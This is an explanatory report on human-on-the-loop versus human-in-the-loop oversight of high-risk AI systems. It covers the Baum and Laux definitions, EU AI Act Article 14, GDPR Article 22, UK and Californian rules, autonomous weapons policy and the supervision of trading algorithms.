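# Human-on-the-loop oversight of high-risk AI: declaring it as a control and proving that it works

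## What on-the-loop and in-the-loop oversight mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. It has two basic forms. In human-in-the-loop oversight, no decision takes effect until a person has contributed to it, for example by approving it. In human-on-the-loop oversight, the system acts by default, and a person outside the decision process can prevent, change or stop what it does. A doctor who must confirm each insulin dose before the patient can load it into a pump is in the loop. An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and halts one that is heading the wrong way is on the loop. The person who watches the system is the supervisor, though laws and standards also use the terms overseer, operator or designated person.

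The difference between on-the-loop and in-the-loop oversight matters most for high-risk AI systems. The EU's 2024 AI Act classes systems as high-risk because of how people use them or the product they are part of, and places them under its strictest requirements short of a ban. Article 14 requires designers of these systems to make sure people can oversee them effectively in use.

The provider and the deployer share the work of oversight. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company builds a system that proposes how much social aid a family should get, the company is the provider and the welfare office that uses it is the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to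 put in place, or do both.

A declared control is a measure that an organisation states in its documents and relies on to keep a named risk acceptable. It can be a physical barrier such as a guard rail, or a person, so the warehouse operator may be the declared control against robots running into staff. Declaring controls is compulsory for high-risk systems. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains in its guide to human oversight that the technical documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including oversight, clearly enough for the authorities to assess it. The people who describe the supervisor's role and those who judge whether the description is true both need a way to tell on-the-loop from in-the-loop oversight without relying on the label in the document.

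### What happens if the person does nothing?

In-the-loop oversight means that the system's decisions wait for a person before they take effect. On-the-loop oversight means that decisions take effect without waiting, but a supervisor who is present can stop or change them. If the supervisor leaves the desk for ten minutes, decisions pile up in the first case and keep taking effect in the second. If the supervisor can never affect the decisions, the system has neither kind of oversight, even if their job title suggests otherwise.

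Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, state this test precisely. They define a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce an output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if two conditions hold. First, the process produces an output in every default run, meaning a run in which nobody outside the process intervenes. Second, in at least one possible run, the person intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides that output, or changes the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch, which can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run.

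The on-the-loop definition is easy to satisfy because it requires only one possible intervention. A person who could in principle override one output in a thousand, with half a second to do it, qualifies. Baum and Laux accept this because they intend the two categories only to describe who causes what. They keep the term "human overseer" for someone who is also systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and in a position to do so, in a way that substantially reduces the risk. They do not specify how much reduction counts as substantial, and they say there is no ground truth for "safe enough". An organisation that shows its supervisor is on the loop has therefore shown that a correction is possible, but not that one is likely.

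Many systems also handle routine cases alone and refer doubtful ones to a person. Read strictly, neither definition fits such a system as a whole, because some of its runs need the person and others do not. Baum and Laux note that the classification always depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Here the natural boundary is between routine and referred cases. The person is in the loop for referred cases and, if able to override the system in routine cases, on the loop for those.

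Watching a shift at work may not show whether a supervisor is on the loop or in the loop either. An on-the-loop supervisor who intervenes becomes necessary to that outcome and, for the moment, looks just like someone in the loop. The difference is that the other outputs of an on-the-loop system take effect without anyone acting on them.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a widely used scale of automation that obscures the difference between in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight by treating it as one more step in the machine's authority. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux argue that this is a change in kind. The do-nothing test supports them, because if the person does nothing, the action is stopped at level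 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The two arrangements can show the same proposal and the same buttons on a screen. If an approval request expires after thirty seconds, the person is in the loop if the expiry cancels the action and on the loop if it releases the action. An assessor can therefore check the timeout setting to help tell which arrangement a product has.

### Sign-offs given without thought

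A clerk who must click "approve" before each decision goes out is in the loop, even if the clerk clicks several hundred times a day without reading. The clerk's judgment adds nothing, but the decisions would stop if the clerk stopped clicking. Baum and Laux put the word "effectively" into their definition for cases like this one, where the system may have already worked out its answer but the answer can't take effect until someone endorses it, however routinely.

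Real users behave much like the clerk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and ask for permission along the way. The requests come so often that users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. These users are still causally in the loop. A setting that lets the agent carry on without asking would take them out of it.

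The inattentive clerk fails to provide oversight. Baum and Laux conclude from this that a process can have a human in the loop without effective human oversight, and that a supervisor on the loop who can monitor and intervene may protect people better. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not compare the two arrangements in an experiment.

The reverse case is a supervisor who watches attentively all night and never intervenes. The outputs would have been the same without the supervisor. Baum and Laux still say this person was doing something, because the supervisor would have corrected a defective output, and much of effective oversight is this kind of vigilance. That seems right, but it makes it hard to prove that the control works, because the system's record of a night with an alert supervisor can look exactly like its record of a night with a sleeping one.

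### Live monitoring, later review and limits set in advance

A supervisor on the loop does not have to watch the system in real time. Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of oversight by when the person acts. In the familiar mode, which they call synchronous, someone watches the system run and can intervene at once.

In later review, or asynchronous oversight, a person reads the logs daily or weekly, after the decisions in them have taken effect, and corrects the system's future behaviour, for instance by adjusting its parameters or ordering its retraining. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a small three-month case. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, looked for undesirable behaviour by the assistant, and had to give feedback on at least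 five conversations a week. Their feedback could change only later answers, and it did so just once during the study, because the lecturer first wanted to know how good the feedback was. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. A study of eight participants on one course cannot show how common such doubt is, though it follows naturally from the arrangement.

The remaining mode is anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits on the system's actions before it runs and nobody watches as it acts. Baum and Laux set three conditions for distinguishing this from ordinary design. The person must set the limits during the system's service life, for a live process. The limits must fit a specific deployment, not merely govern the system's behaviour in general. The person must also be able to review how the system has behaved and revise the limits.

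A person who set a threshold last month is arguably not supervising anything today. Baum and Laux partly concede this. They describe limits set in advance as a different kind of control, one that concerns the range of permissible decisions rather than individual ones, and they count a given instance as human oversight only if it meets their further conditions of preparation and real capacity. Once the system is running, only live monitoring can change an individual decision. Where a single wrong action does the damage, later review can at best keep it from happening again, and limits set in advance help only against the kinds of action that somebody foresaw.

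Baum and Laux class delayed review with live monitoring, however long the delay, if the reviewer can still change a result before it takes effect. They call this "synchronous with latency". An example is a system that scores applications all day and sends out the results the next morning, after a person has looked through the batch. However, they describe such decisions as "released only after batch review", and if release requires the reviewer's approval, the reviewer is in the loop by their own rule on sign-offs. The reviewer is on the loop only if the batch goes out in the morning whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

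Supervisors who act at the same moment can still form their judgments differently. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate dimension of their taxonomy, which also applies to people in the loop. They give two examples of people on the loop. A warehouse operator watches camera feeds and decides independently whether the robots are doing something foolish. A clinician oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has come to identify high-risk patients the way the system's models do. Baum and Laux consider this second position precarious because the clinician's corrections draw on the same picture of risk they are supposed to check. The difference between the two supervisors is a matter of degree, and Baum and Laux leave its measurement to future research.

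### One vehicle, several arrangements

A product usually makes many kinds of decision, and the do-nothing test can give a different result for each. Baum and Laux show this with an imagined automated vehicle, which is broken down by function below.

| Function | If the person does nothing | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the destination | The vehicle gets no new destination | In the loop |
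| Changing lanes, where the vehicle must ask for confirmation | The vehicle stays in its lane | In the loop |
| Choosing a route around traffic | The vehicle takes the route it has picked | On the loop, live |
| Driving itself | The vehicle drives on, and the driver can take over | On the loop, live |
| Emergency braking | The vehicle brakes, too fast for anyone to intervene | On the loop in advance, if a person can adjust when and how readily it brakes |

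If nobody can adjust the braking thresholds, that function has no one on the loop. Calling the whole vehicle "human-on-the-loop" in a manual would be wrong for the first two rows and misleading for the last. A declaration therefore has to name the function it covers, and a product of any complexity will need several declarations.

The table also puts one driver in both roles at once. Baum and Laux see a tension in this, since a person who has to act for the process to work is part of it and may lack the distance to judge it. They also mention automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. When no other supervisor is available, as is often the case, they suggest having someone elsewhere in the organisation review the system's overall pattern of behaviour, and designing the system to flag any disagreement between the operator's judgment and an independent benchmark. They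 say that neither remedy removes the tension.

### Where the terms come from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply responses that developers could use to train the system further. These separate origins help explain why the phrase now covers such different jobs. Baum and Laux observe that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator who labels training examples when prompted by a learning system and to a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. If the recommendation takes effect unless the manager objects, the manager is on the loop.

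The contrast between "in" and "on" has an especially long history in the weapons debate. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quoted a US Air Force prediction that people would increasingly move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The report sorted robotic weapons into three groups by how much human involvement they need to select targets and deliver force. In-the-loop weapons act only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons act under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons act without any human input.

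Air defence systems in the same report show how much depends on what happens when the operator does nothing. Israel's Iron Dome proposes a response to each incoming rocket, and an operator must immediately decide whether to fire. It doesn't launch without a command, so the operator is in the loop, though only briefly. Accounts of the American C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, conflict. A US Army publication said an operator certified the target, which suggests that firing required human approval. The military writer Peter W. Singer described only a veto, which the operator had half a second to use. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator who monitored Germany's Mantis system had any power to override it. The organisation classed all these defence systems as automatic, a step short of full autonomy. However, its definition of a fully autonomous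 weapon includes any weapon whose operator is nominally on the loop but supervises so little that the weapon in effect runs without one.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, came out two days after that report. It calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected, and "human-supervised autonomous" if it selects and engages targets itself but is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched semi-autonomous weapons to in-the-loop oversight and human-supervised ones to on-the-loop. The match is close, but the Pentagon's definition of human-supervised weapons includes a deadline, so an override that comes after unacceptable damage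 does not meet it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the earlier text, kept the deadline and changed "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised".

Many people have since claimed that the Directive requires a human in the loop, which it does not. Michael Horowitz, formerly the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite this nonexistent requirement. Before the 2023 reissue, the Washington think tank CSIS had pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy.

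The loop terms were part of EU policy by April 2019, when the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines for trustworthy AI. The first of the group's seven requirements was human agency and oversight, and the group listed human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve it. A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system. Article 14 of the AI Act contains none of the three terms. Baum and Laux believe it still requires on-the-loop oversight, but that is a question of legal interpretation.

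### The same word for different arrangements

These terms do not yet have a settled usage. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reported that people routinely conflate the categories of weapon autonomy. One of its examples is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop". The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator makes the final call on whether to engage each target. This means the drone reportedly has a human in the loop when it is used. The people who deployed it had chosen stricter oversight than Anduril's label suggested, because the label described what the drone could do.

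In Europe, the disagreement is about when a person intervenes. AESIA's guide defines human-on-the-loop as intervention *a posteriori*, meaning that the action is fully automated and a person must be able to reverse it later. It defines human-in-the-loop as human intervention in every action, which it calls *ex ante* oversight. The guide usually recommends human-in-the-loop for high-risk systems and advises against on-the-loop, because the effects on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. The guide is not binding, and it is not quite consistent. Its introduction describes "human control" as the ability to intervene during a system's life cycle and to monitor its operation, which is much closer to the usual meaning of on-the-loop.

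AESIA's two categories leave out the most familiar case, a supervisor who watches a system live and can veto an action before it takes effect. This supervisor neither validates every action nor waits until afterwards to correct it. The agency's reason for caution, that the harm may already be done, is much weaker here, provided the veto can come in time. AESIA's notion of reversal is also hard to place in Baum and Laux's scheme, where later review changes the system's future behaviour but does not undo past decisions. For example, neither vocabulary is a good fit for a welfare office that recovers a wrongly paid grant.

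A provider that uses the label "human-on-the-loop" without explaining it risks being misread. If the provider means a live veto, a Spanish assessor may still take the label to mean correction after the event. It is safer to state what the system does if the supervisor does nothing, and how late the supervisor can still change the result.

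## When the law requires approval of each decision and when supervision is enough

The law can rule out on-the-loop oversight. Two EU regulations matter most here. The AI Act sets out how people must be able to oversee a high-risk system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about individuals without real human involvement. Many systems fall under both, and oversight that satisfies the AI Act can still break the GDPR.

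### A human in the loop does not lower the risk class

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding an approval step does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Annex III to the AI Act lists eight sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and migration, and names particular uses within each. In the Commission's view, a system's class under this list depends only on whether its intended purpose includes one of those uses. Human involvement doesn't change that purpose, so it doesn't affect the class. Oversight is a duty that applies to systems already classed as high-risk.

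The person's role can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls under a listed use but poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work or improves something a person has already finished. Evidence about what people do in the process can help show that the system's task is that limited. Software that converts benefit applications to a common format for a caseworker may well qualify. The exemption is never open to a system that profiles people, so software that scores the applicants doesn't qualify, however carefully the caseworker checks each score.

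The Commission also anticipates some ways providers might try to avoid the list. If a provider splits a system into modules that each look harmless, the Commission would assess them together wherever their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work through linked actions. A provider also cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses while its sales material promotes them, because the Commission looks at the whole presentation of the product.

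AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can become high-risk by a separate route, which the EU narrowed in 2026. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, AI that only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no health or safety risk. The change also affects critical infrastructure, where Annex III covers only safety components.

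The European Commission published its draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. The final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft covers only classification. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would be the natural place for its view of Article 14. Anyone about to commit to a design should check whether those guidelines have been published.

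### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Because the oversight must be effective, having a person present who can't influence anything does not meet the requirement.

Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together* that the Act does not make human autonomy an explicit aim of oversight, although earlier EU policy documents connected the two. Since the purpose of oversight under the Act is to reduce risk, it makes sense to judge an arrangement by how much risk it removes.

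Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". No single arrangement satisfies this for every system. Having a supervisor check a dashboard every hour may be enough for a system whose mistakes take a day to matter, but far too infrequent if they matter within a minute.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

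- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools and methods are available;
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

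These abilities depend on each other. A supervisor with a working stop button will rarely know when to press it without knowing how the system normally behaves. The ability to stay aware of automation bias is also oddly weak, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

Article 14(4) concerns what the provider must make possible. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article sets a reaction time, a staffing level or a share of errors that supervisors have to catch, so organisations have to set these figures themselves and be ready to defend them. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the Act for lacking provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long human oversight should last.

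Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. By the do-nothing test this is human-in-the-loop oversight, because nothing happens to the person identified unless the reviewers confirm the match. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door for an employee.

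EU or national law may exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement where it considers the requirement disproportionate. A police force can't make that judgment itself. The exception is striking because a false match in these fields can cost someone their liberty. But Articles 5 and 26 of the Act forbid decisions with adverse legal effects on a person if they rest solely on the output of a remote biometric identification system, whether it works live or on recorded footage. A force exempt from the two-person rule therefore still needs a person to make such decisions.

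### When the duties begin

The EU has postponed all this. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set two new dates for high-risk systems:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

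The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page confirms. It did move machinery to a part of Annex I where some of the Act's obligations no longer apply directly, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the others were still in development. AESIA's guide identifies prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, as the relevant standard here. A system that follows a harmonised standard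 is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, but providers cannot rely on that presumption for human oversight until prEN 18229-1 is finished.

The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission's May draft set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, the original start date, so anyone relying on this exemption should check the amended Article 111. The postponement does not affect the GDPR, which already applies.

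### Does Article 14 allow a system to act by default?

AESIA prefers approval of each decision for high-risk systems, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. It gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a doctor must validate or adjust each insulin dose, because a wrong dose could immediately endanger the patient. In the second, an official must validate each amount of social aid, because the decision greatly affects the family and is not urgent.

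Baum and Laux come close to the opposite position. They read the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system as a demand for on-the-loop oversight. In their view, someone who has to approve each decision is part of the process and, in that role, isn't overseeing it. Some of this follows from their definition of an overseer rather than from the law, and they say that they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms.

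The text supports Baum and Laux on the practical point that a high-risk system may act by default. Paragraph 4 refers to supervisors who "reverse" an output and "interrupt" a system, and both words fit a system that is already acting. Paragraph 5 is better evidence because it explicitly requires approval before action for only one kind of system, and introduces this as a requirement "in addition" to the ordinary measures. If every high-risk decision already needed one person's approval, paragraph 5 would only have had to raise the number to two.

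Baum and Laux's stronger claim, that Article 14 oversight is on-the-loop by nature, fits the text less well. The warning about automation bias in paragraph 4 applies particularly to systems that give recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which usually have a human in the loop. Paragraph 5 requires the oversight measures to ensure the confirmation by two people. Baum and Laux could reply that this confirmation is an extra step added to oversight, and the words "in addition" give them some support. A more cautious reading is that Article 14 requires a real ability to correct the system, whether the human is in the loop or on the loop. The official who signs off each aid payment must also be able to notice when the system starts to go wrong and stop using it.

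AESIA's concern has a basis in paragraphs 2 and 3, which require oversight to aim at preventing or minimising harm and to be commensurate with the risk. If a wrong action does irreversible damage before a supervisor can notice it, supervision can't prevent the harm, and approval may be the only measure that meets these requirements. But this argument applies to particular functions and can't support a general rule against on-the-loop oversight. It has little force when errors take hours to cause harm and a supervisor can fully undo them in ten minutes. Approval can also be impossible. A doctor can check a dose that a patient takes once a day, but not each change made by a pump that adjusts the flow of insulin every few minutes.

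The two sides also differ more in vocabulary than in substance. AESIA uses "on-the-loop" to mean correction after the event, which is the weakest form of what Baum and Laux mean by the term, and says only that this is "not particularly recommended". It accepts that there are often too many actions for people to intervene in each one. It leaves the choice of arrangement to the deployer, expects the provider to build the mechanisms for it, and wants a means of immediate shutdown whichever the deployer chooses.

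On balance, Article 14 permits on-the-loop oversight of a high-risk system but does not presume it to be adequate. The provider has to show, for each function, that a supervisor can prevent serious harm or undo it in time. In Spain, an assessor may start from AESIA's advice, so a provider there should expect to explain why approval of each decision is unnecessary or unworkable, based on how quickly harm occurs and whether it can be undone.

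Other EU laws can require approval where Article 14 does not. For example, the EU directive on airline passenger records requires staff to review each automated match before the authorities act on it. Corrêa and colleagues cite the Court of Justice's judgment on these records among the cases that link human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions.

### Decisions about people under the GDPR

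Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples include refusing a loan or stopping a benefit. Most control of physical equipment, such as choosing a warehouse robot's route, is not covered because it does not involve decisions about a person.

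On-the-loop oversight is hard to reconcile with this rule. Suppose a system stops 1,000 benefit payments in a day while a supervisor watches the totals on a screen and reverses five of the decisions. The other 995 are very probably "solely automated", because the supervisor could have intervened in them but took no part in making them. This is true even if the supervisor is alert, well trained and meets every requirement of Article 14.

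One possible defence is Baum and Laux's argument that a supervisor who examines an output and deliberately leaves it alone has, in a sense, certified it. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision, and who considers the relevant data. A supervisor who opens every case, weighs it and lets it through might meet this standard, even though the system would have gone ahead anyway. However, this takes about as much work as approving every case and leaves the organisation with a harder legal argument, so if people are going to read every file, it is better to make the system wait for their approval.

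The opposite mistake is to assume that any approval step takes a decision outside Article 22. Two judgments show why it may not.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave her only general information, saying that it just supplied scores and its clients made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan. The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't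 know how the score worked. It added that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person concerned invokes it.

A human signature later in the process may therefore come too late. If loan officers almost always follow the score, the score itself may be the legally relevant decision, and no human was involved in making it. This depends on how people use the output, so an organisation needs to know how often its reviewers depart from it.

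The Uber case concerned the quality of the human review. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud, and it argued that employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. Uber had not shown what the employees contributed or what qualifications they had for the task, and the appeal court regarded their intervention as little more than symbolic. Uber lost on this point largely because it lacked evidence about its reviewers, which careful records could have provided.

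In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, the consultant Hennis (2026) also concludes from the Uber case that Article 22 of the GDPR "does not follow the developer and deployer split" of the AI Act. Uber used a system it had built itself, while SCHUFA built one whose results other companies used. Article 22 applied to both, so an organisation cannot work out its position under the GDPR from its role under the AI Act.

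These judgments also weaken a contrast that Baum and Laux draw between Article 22 and Article 14. On their reading, the wording of Article 22 tests whether a person was present in the decision chain, which a perfunctory approval can satisfy, while Article 14 tests whether the person was effective. But as the authorities and the Amsterdam court apply Article 22, a perfunctory approval is not enough. The two articles still differ because Article 22 concerns each individual decision, while Article 14 concerns the capacity to oversee the system.

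### The safeguards an organisation then owes

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Necessity is a demanding condition that lower cost alone does not meet. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

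If the ground is contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the ground is a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The organisation must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that this information includes an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to the person's data.

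The on-the-loop supervisor may not be able to do the work that the right to human intervention requires. The supervisor watches many decisions for signs that the system is failing, while the person who handles a complaint examines one decision in depth, after it has taken effect, and needs to hear the complainant's side. An organisation that runs an on-the-loop system for decisions about people should plan for both jobs. It should also pass complaints to the supervisor, because ten complaints about the same error may reveal a fault that the dashboard did not show.

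The European Commission's proposals of November 2025 would also amend the GDPR, including Article 22. In the summer of 2026, White & Case reported that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating these amendments and that none had become law.

### The United Kingdom's more permissive rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that EU authorities and courts had to read into the word "solely". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The larger change is that UK law now generally permits significant automated decisions with safeguards and keeps strict limits mainly for those that use sensitive data, whereas EU law prohibits them unless one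 of the three grounds applies. The safeguards require the organisation to inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

An on-the-loop system that makes significant decisions about people is therefore easier to justify in the UK than in the EU. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the government's approach and the new Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", as Computer Weekly reported. The safeguards remain, but a person in the UK will more often have to challenge a decision that an organisation in the EU would have needed specific grounds to automate.

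*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, explains that human review has two roles in data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a required safeguard. Offering a review after a complaint meets the safeguard requirement, but the original decision remains solely automated.

Many organisations seem not to know whether the law requires a person to approve each of their decisions. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to an account on the legal website Chambers, it concluded that many employers who recruit this way were probably relying on solely automated decisions, with legal or similarly significant effects on applicants, without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to estimate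 how common the problem is across the country, but the finding suggests that an employer's belief that "a person is involved" is poor evidence that its decisions are not solely automated.

In its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It warns that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement in automated decisions, and argues that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, agrees but adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. This is especially important for on-the-loop supervisors, who can have excellent judgment and still be too late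 to act on it. The committee's recommendations are not law, and Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline for a response passed without any commitments.

### California's definition of human involvement

California has written the most concrete test for human involvement. Regulations under the state's consumer privacy law cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to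 make or change the decision.

A typical on-the-loop supervisor fails this test for every decision they don't examine. The regulations require a review of the output itself, so training and the power to override are not enough. A business may still use the technology without this review, but it must notify people in advance, give them access to information about how the technology was used, and in many cases let them opt out. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

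The three Californian conditions are also a useful working test outside California. They cover much the same requirements as the European authorities' guidelines (competence, authority and attention to the relevant data), but in a form that an assessor can check case by case. Failing them is a strong sign that a decision is solely automated under EU or UK law too, although passing them does not guarantee compliance with either.

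### Choosing the arrangement

The table applies to one function at a time. If several rows fit, the strictest one applies. Sector-specific rules can be stricter still.

| Result | When it applies | What the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Remote biometric identification; any function for which another law demands individual review; in the EU, a significant decision about a person that none of the three GDPR grounds covers; a high-risk function whose errors do serious harm before a supervisor could prevent or undo it | Reviewers with the competence, information, time and authority to refuse, and two of them for biometric identification unless legislation lifts that rule |
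| Supervision allowed with safeguards | In the EU, a significant decision about a person that is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by explicit consent; in the UK, most significant decisions that use no sensitive data; in California, significant decisions without human involvement | In the EU and UK, information for the person, human intervention on request and a way to contest the decision; in California, notice, access, and an opt-out or human appeal where the rules require it; Article 14 measures as well if the system is high-risk under the AI Act |
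| Supervision allowed | The function makes no significant decisions about individuals, and a supervisor can prevent or undo serious harm in time | For a high-risk system, the five abilities in Article 14 and reasons why the measures match the risk |

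## How trading, driverless vehicle and machinery rules define a supervisor

Article 14 of the AI Act sets no reaction time or staffing level for oversight. Regulators in some other fields accepted years ago that nobody would approve each action, and wrote more detailed rules. EU law has covered trading algorithms this way since 2018. Germany created a legal role for supervisors of driverless vehicles in 2021, and the EU's new machinery rules describe a supervisory function for machines that move and work on their own. Not all of these are AI laws. Many trading algorithms follow fixed rules, and the AI Act does not list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. Following one of these regimes does not prove compliance with Article 14, but an organisation can borrow from them.

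### Two people watch each trading algorithm

In algorithmic trading, software decides details such as when to send an order, at what price and for how many shares. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out what investment firms must have in place to trade this way. A firm is exempt from most of the testing requirements if its algorithm only proposes trades and a person executes each one by hand, but it needs live supervision if orders go to market automatically.

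Two parties must monitor the trading in real time while the firm is sending orders: the trader in charge of the algorithm, and either the firm's risk management or an independent risk control function. The second party must not be subordinate to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. Requiring both makes sense because the trader understands the strategy best but may also be the most reluctant to stop it.

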